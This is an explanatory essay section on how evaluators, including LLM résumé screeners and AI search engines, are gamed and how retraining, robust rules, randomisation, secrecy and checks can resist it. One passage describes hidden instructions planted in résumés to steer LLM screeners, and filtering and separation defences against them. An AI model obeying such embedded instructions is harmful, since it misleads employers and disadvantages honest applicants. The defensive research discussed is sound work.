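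## Can an evaluator be retrained or redesigned to stay accurate?

Arena has rewritten its rules several times as developers and voters adapted to them. Most owners of learned evaluators take the simpler step of retraining the model on recent data. Candidates then respond to the new model, so each round of retraining changes the data for the next one.

### When does retraining settle down?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard theory of this loop. It defines a performative prediction as one that influences the outcome it predicts.

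Suppose an employer deducts points from every test score to allow for gaming. Each year, it sets the deduction to the average number of points that applicants faked the year before. With no deduction, applicants fake 10 points on average, and each point the employer deducts leads them to fake another half a point. The deduction then follows

next deduction = 10 + 0.5 × last deduction.

The deduction starts at 0, rises to 10, 15 and 17.5, and approaches 20, with each round halving the remaining distance. At 20, applicants fake exactly 20 points, so the employer sees no reason in the data to change it. If each deducted point led applicants to fake another 1.2 points, the deduction would go from 0 to 10, 22 and 36.4, and keep growing.

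The general condition has the same form. Let ε be the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. Training minimises a loss, a number that is higher when predictions are worse. Let γ be the least curvature the loss can have around its minimum, and β the most that its slope can change when the data shift by one unit. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Each round then reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. In the example, γ/β is 1, and ε is 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

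Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any part of the condition is not met. In one of their examples, people's response switches abruptly, and retraining alternates between two models forever. Something similar could happen with hidden text. If applicants hide text only when the employer doesn't check for it, an employer who checks will find none and may stop checking to save money. The next applicants will then hide text again.

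*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how economists met a version of this problem in the 1950s. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true even if people react to it, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

### A stable model can still be inaccurate

A model is stable if training it again on the data it produces would return the same model. A stable model can still be a poor one. In the example, deducting 20 points is right on average, but it leaves applicants in the wrong order if some fake 10 points and others fake 30. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them.

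The earlier model in which a score mixes quality with gaming ability shows how bad a stable evaluator can be. With w as the weight the employer gives the score, and m as the stakes or how easy the score is to manipulate, retraining sets

new w = 1/(1 + m²w²).

When m is 1, the weight starts at 1, moves to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.68. When m is 10, it swings between about 0.99 and 0.01 and never settles. People game the score so heavily at a weight of 0.99 that it is nearly worthless, but hardly anyone games it at 0.01, so it looks trustworthy again.

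An employer could stop the swings by moving only halfway to the new weight each time, and w would then settle at 0.20. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that a related method, retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest, converges for a broader class of problems. But even at the stable weight of 0.20, the score's correlation with quality is only 0.45.

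Perdomo and colleagues show that under somewhat different conditions, the stable model is close to the one with the smallest possible error when people respond weakly. Even the model with the smallest error may not be what the user wants, because a model can also reduce its error by changing people. Suppose one group of new employees would succeed 70% of the time and another 30%, and each group's success rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50%, and falls by 2 for every 10 points below. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and both predictions come true. If a model instead predicts 83% and 17%, the actual rates are 77% and 23%, so both predictions are wrong. Yet its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because pushing the groups apart makes the outcomes less uncertain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as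 opposed to learning.

### Who moves first?

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order of play depends on how quickly each side updates, whereas the usual model assumes that the designer publishes a rule and candidates respond to it. The side that updates more slowly leads, and the other side responds. Spammers can tune their emails to a filter that stays the same for months. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, they have to plan for how the filter will react. Some ride-sharing drivers have used a pricing algorithm's reaction to their advantage by logging off together, waiting for it to raise fares, and then logging back on.

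Zrnic and colleagues prove that both the candidates and the evaluator can do better when the candidates move first and the evaluator responds. The proof covers logistic regression, a common type of classifier, when candidates can change their features but not the quality the evaluator is trying to predict.

The result treats the candidates as a group with a shared strategy, which fits coordinated drivers better than job applicants. One applicant has almost no effect on the retrained model, so each still gains by gaming it, even if they would all prefer that nobody did. An employer would also struggle to adapt faster than applicants, because it may take months to find out how well a new hire performs, while an applicant can rewrite a résumé in minutes. AI search engines can adapt more easily, since they can detect changes to pages and update their rankings quickly.

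### Giving less weight to what people can fake

Raising the threshold corrects for the average amount of gaming. An evaluator can also rely less on the score, which makes gaming less worthwhile. Frankel and Kartik show that an evaluator should give a manipulable score less weight than retraining would, and stick to that weight. In the model with gaming ability, the best fixed weight w satisfies 2m²w³ + w = 1. The errors below are average squared errors, scaled so that ignoring the score gives an error of 1.

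| m | Stable weight under retraining | Error | Best fixed weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

The error falls by only 4 to 9%, though candidates spend 25 to 35% less on gaming. Most of the benefit comes from discounting the score. An employer who kept the weight at 1, which was right before anyone gamed, would have an error of 1 when m is 1 and 100 when m is 10.

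The design holds up under wide adoption, since the model already assumes that everyone games, but it is hard to stick to. If m is 1 and the employer uses a weight of 0.59, people game less, and retraining on the new data gives a weight of 0.74, which undoes the policy. Competition also undoes it. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks, so a government might need to impose the policy. Good candidates also lose out, because an honest high score counts for less.

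### A field experiment in Kenya

An evaluator that uses many features can put less weight on those that are easy to fake and more on those that are hard to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They built an app modelled on lending apps that assess borrowers by their phone use.

Researchers first recorded how people used their phones when they had no reason to change. Then they paid randomly chosen participants to change one behaviour at a time, for example with 3 shillings for each text message sent. This showed how hard each behaviour was to fake. Texts were easier to fake than calls, and outgoing messages and calls were easier than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found faking 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

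In one experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if an app guessed that they were, for example, a high earner. Some of them saw the formula the app used. Disclosing the formula reduced the predictive performance of standard rules by 23% on average, but only by about 8% for rules designed to account for how hard behaviour is to fake. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) reports that participants who saw the formula tended to change the right behaviours, though by widely varying amounts. Those who didn't see it often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

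This is unusually direct evidence that a redesign can work on real people. But phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income even before anyone gamed the app, so there was little accuracy to protect. The participants also weren't competing for limited places, and each formula applied for only a week at a time.

The method's main cost is measuring how hard each behaviour is to fake. An appendix to a later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), looks at asking people hypothetical questions instead, which is cheaper. The table shows the errors the researchers' model predicts for the income rule.

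| Rule | Typical error if secret | Typical error if public |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.57 | $3.88 |
| Robust, costs from a survey | $3.58 | $3.64 |
| Robust, costs from the experiment | $3.58 | $3.59 |

The survey version gets about 80% of the benefit. For a similar rule that estimated intelligence, disclosure made almost no difference to any version, so the extra work would have been wasted.

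Björkegren and colleagues also compared their method with retraining in a simulation. Once people responded to the standard rule, its error was 3,961, compared with about 10 for giving everyone the average. Retraining on all the data so far cut the error to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4, but needed about a thousand rounds to get close to the 1.94 of their robust rule. Retraining on only the latest data never settled. The researchers chose this example to show how badly standard methods can fail, so other cases may be milder.

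The robust rule depends on knowing how hard each behavior is to fake. When the researchers made it overestimate this difficulty by a factor of two and ignore how one kind of faking affects another, its error rose to 10.8, about as bad as using no data. Two rounds of retraining then brought the error down to 2.5. A rough estimate followed by retraining may therefore be the most practical approach, especially when a new tool such as an LLM suddenly makes something easier to fake.

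### Rewriting every résumé

Some applicants have better LLMs than others. To offset this, *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the employer use its own LLM to rewrite every résumé. The screener then considers both the rewritten version and the one the applicant submitted.

The idea depends on a second rewrite adding little to the first, and the researchers found that it does add little. They also found that how much a rewrite raised scores depended on the LLM. For a product manager job, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 made résumés from the wrong occupation score about as well as unedited résumés from the right one. Cheaper models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, hardly raised scores on average.

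Suppose a qualified applicant passes 80% of the time with an expensive LLM and 40% of the time without one. The employer's rewrite passes 70% of the time, whichever version it starts from. If the applicant gets through when either the submitted version or the rewrite passes, their chances rise to 94% with the expensive LLM and 82% without it, and the gap falls from 40 percentage points to 12. A second independent rewrite would cut the gap to 3.6 points. Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap disappears as the number of rewrites grows.

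But extra chances also help unqualified applicants. If each version of an unqualified applicant's résumé has a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten versions passes. The researchers avoid this problem in their guarantees by assuming a threshold so strict that no unqualified applicant ever passes. Few real screeners could set a threshold that strict without rejecting many qualified applicants.

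The scheme works at any adoption rate because the employer gives the tool to everyone. But it can't recover evidence that the tool removes, such as writing ability in a job that requires it. It also doesn't remove lies, since a false qualification would survive the rewrite. The employer pays for the extra processing and takes on the new risk that its own LLM might invent something. Cohen and colleagues told the models not to add facts and found no inventions in the rewrites they inspected, but they didn't inspect them all.

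### Choosing the rule at random

If applicants know that one test decides everything, they can put all their effort into faking it. An employer could have two tests and toss a coin for each applicant to decide which one counts. Suppose qualified applicants pass both tests honestly and unqualified ones fail both. If faking a test costs 60% of the job's value, faking a single known test is worthwhile. With the coin toss, faking one test gives only a 50% chance of the job, and faking both costs 120% of its value, so neither is worthwhile.

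If faking a test costs 40% of the job's value, an applicant will fake both tests and still come out ahead. If it costs more than 100%, nobody will fake even one test that they know they will be given. Randomising between the two tests therefore helps only when the cost of faking one is between 50% and 100% of the job's value.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, found the same pattern on three real datasets. An even mixture of two decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions, beat the best single tree at intermediate gaming costs. Adding more trees brought little further benefit. They also proved that the best random mixture is never worse than the best fixed rule, which is true almost by definition because a mixture can put all its weight on one rule.

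Randomising between rules should still work when gaming is widespread, provided places aren't limited, because it reduces each candidate's incentive to game the evaluator, whatever the others do. It is less promising for résumés and web pages, because text is so easy to change that candidates can often prepare for both rules at once. It also harms honest candidates who would pass under one rule but not the other, because their result depends on luck. Björkegren and colleagues object that random rules defeat one purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how an evaluator will judge them.

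### Keeping the rule secret

Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain from time to time. Secrecy can work while candidates act alone. In Geary and Gouk's experiments, hiding a fixed rule sometimes protected it better than choosing among rules at random, but that advantage disappeared once candidates pooled a few observations of the rule's decisions. Choosing at random still helped, because candidates who know the possible rules and their probabilities can't predict which one they will face.

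Secrecy is therefore likely to become less effective as gaming spreads, because more people can share what they observe. It also favours candidates with good connections or paid advisers over those who have to guess. The Kenyan experiment suggests that companies may overestimate the value of secrecy, because disclosure did much less damage to rules already designed with gaming in mind.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that courts and regulators shouldn't accept claims about the risk of gaming at face value, because a decision-maker can use them to hide a biased or careless system. Disclosure can also be partial. An employer can publish its screener's error rates without helping anyone game it. If those rates differ sharply between groups, or the screener makes far more of one type of error than the other, the employer would have to justify keeping other information secret. A regulator could then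 see details that applicants don't.

### Blocking hidden text and checking claims

Hidden text is one of the easier tactics to block, because software can compare what it extracts from a file with what a reader would see. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested two defences against hidden instructions. Filtering removes hidden text, odd characters and phrases that look like instructions. Separation puts the résumé inside a marked block and tells the LLM never to follow instructions within it.

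In Barach's test on 104 synthetic documents, every attack worked without a defence, 16.7% worked with filtering alone, and none worked with separation alone. But separation was bound to succeed, because the test used a simulated screener, a program that looks for commands only outside the marked block. A real LLM reads the whole prompt and might still obey a command inside the block. The result shows that filters miss some paraphrased instructions, but it can't show how well separation works in practice.

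Separation also doesn't address the most common kind of hidden text, ordinary material such as lists of skills. An employer can deal with both kinds by scoring only the visible page. This works no matter how many applicants hide text. It is also fairer than rejecting them, because an applicant whose template left stray text behind isn't penalized.

Some applicants would then move their claims onto the visible page. Barach notes that every attack his detector missed was visible, so a recruiter could notice it. That helps with commands, which look odd on a résumé, but a false qualification looks like any other line, so someone has to check whether it is true.

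The number of checks an employer needs depends on how many people game. In the earlier example of ten applicants for one job, suppose every check costs the same and reveals exactly how many points an applicant faked. The employer checks the highest scorer, corrects the score, and repeats this until no unchecked score is higher than the best checked one. If nobody games, one check confirms that B should get the job. If only F games, the employer needs two checks, and if everyone games, it needs four. B gets the job each time. Checking therefore still picks the right applicant when gaming is widespread, but it costs the employer more, and it wouldn't help with polished wording that contains no false claim.

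### Rewarding facts in AI search

An AI search engine can penalise pages that seem designed to attract citations. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, simulated five rounds in which websites rewrote their product pages and the search engine warned its LLM about manipulation. The warning became less effective after the early rounds, and the pages accumulated unsupported claims.

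One theory suggests that penalties on manipulative tactics weaken because they also demote good pages that use those tactics. The more strongly quality correlates with manipulation, the smaller the best penalty, and beyond a certain point the best penalty is zero. This is a particular problem when the tactics are widespread, because good pages are then likely to use them too.

Xu and colleagues therefore add a reward for making facts easier to find. The search engine compares each page with its earlier version and gives credit for highlighting facts that the earlier version supported. In their example, a page about earphones earns credit for highlighting the battery life, sweat resistance and weight, but none for "industry-leading". The search engine subtracts the credit from the page's suspicion score, then moves the pages with the lowest scores up. A cap on the credit stops websites from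 gaining endlessly by listing more facts.

In tests on three benchmarks, the method had the best combined score for resisting manipulation and keeping answers useful, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points. If every website adopted the rewarded tactic, they still couldn't all gain citations from one another, but readers would get clearer pages, whereas readers gain nothing when websites compete by inserting praise.

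The method can be gamed because it counts a fact as supported if it appeared on the old page, whether or not it is true. A website could publish a false battery life first and highlight it later. A page with no earlier version is neither rewarded nor penalized, so an owner might also escape the penalty by moving the text to a new address. The search engine has to store old pages and pay for an LLM to compare them. Pages with few checkable facts, such as opinion or advice, benefit less.

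### Testing an evaluator at every adoption rate

How well the best designs work depends on who is gaming the evaluator and how many are doing it. The same is true of the ranking method that resists cloned AI models. A useful test therefore runs the same evaluator on the same candidates several times, varying the share who use the tactic. The tester needs candidates of known quality, such as the synthetic résumés that Castleman and colleagues built. For each share, the tester randomly chooses which candidates use the tactic, records the evaluator's accuracy and the results for candidates who used it and those who didn't, and repeats this with new random choices.

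The earlier model shows why all three are necessary. In that model, a tactic adds 2 points and the employer hires the top tenth of a large pool.

| Share who game | Adopter's chance of a job | Abstainer's chance of a job | Average quality of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 69% | 10% | 1.57 |
| 20% | 41% | 2% | 1.07 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.4% | 1.29 |
| 90% | 11% | 0.1% | 1.53 |
| 100% | 10% | – | 1.57 |

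Testing only at 0% and 100% adoption would show no loss of accuracy and miss the large fall in between. At 90% adoption, an adopter has an 11% chance and an abstainer has almost none, so the incentive to adopt is still about 11 percentage points. Recording only the adopters would miss this incentive and make gaming look almost irrelevant, because their chance is just 1 point above the 10% they would have if nobody gamed.

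Steps of 25 percentage points would miss the lowest point in this example, so runs with a single adopter and at 5%, 10% and 20% adoption are worth adding.

After testing random adoption, the tester should repeat the runs with weak candidates doing most of the gaming, and with some candidates using a better tool than others. A fixed tactic is also too easy a test for a defence, because real candidates look for ways around it. Björkegren and colleagues held focus groups to find the most effective ways to fake each behaviour, then told all their participants about them. An employer could pay people to beat its screener, retrain it on the results, and repeat the test.

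Each defence also needs to be tested at 0% adoption, when no candidate is gaming the evaluator. Any loss of accuracy then comes from the defence itself, and every candidate it wrongly rejects is honest.

Testing a live system is harder because an employer sees how well people perform only if it hires them. The employer could interview a small random sample of the applicants its screener rejects, using interviewers who don't know the scores. If those applicants do about as well in the interviews as the ones the screener passed, the screener no longer separates stronger applicants from weaker ones.
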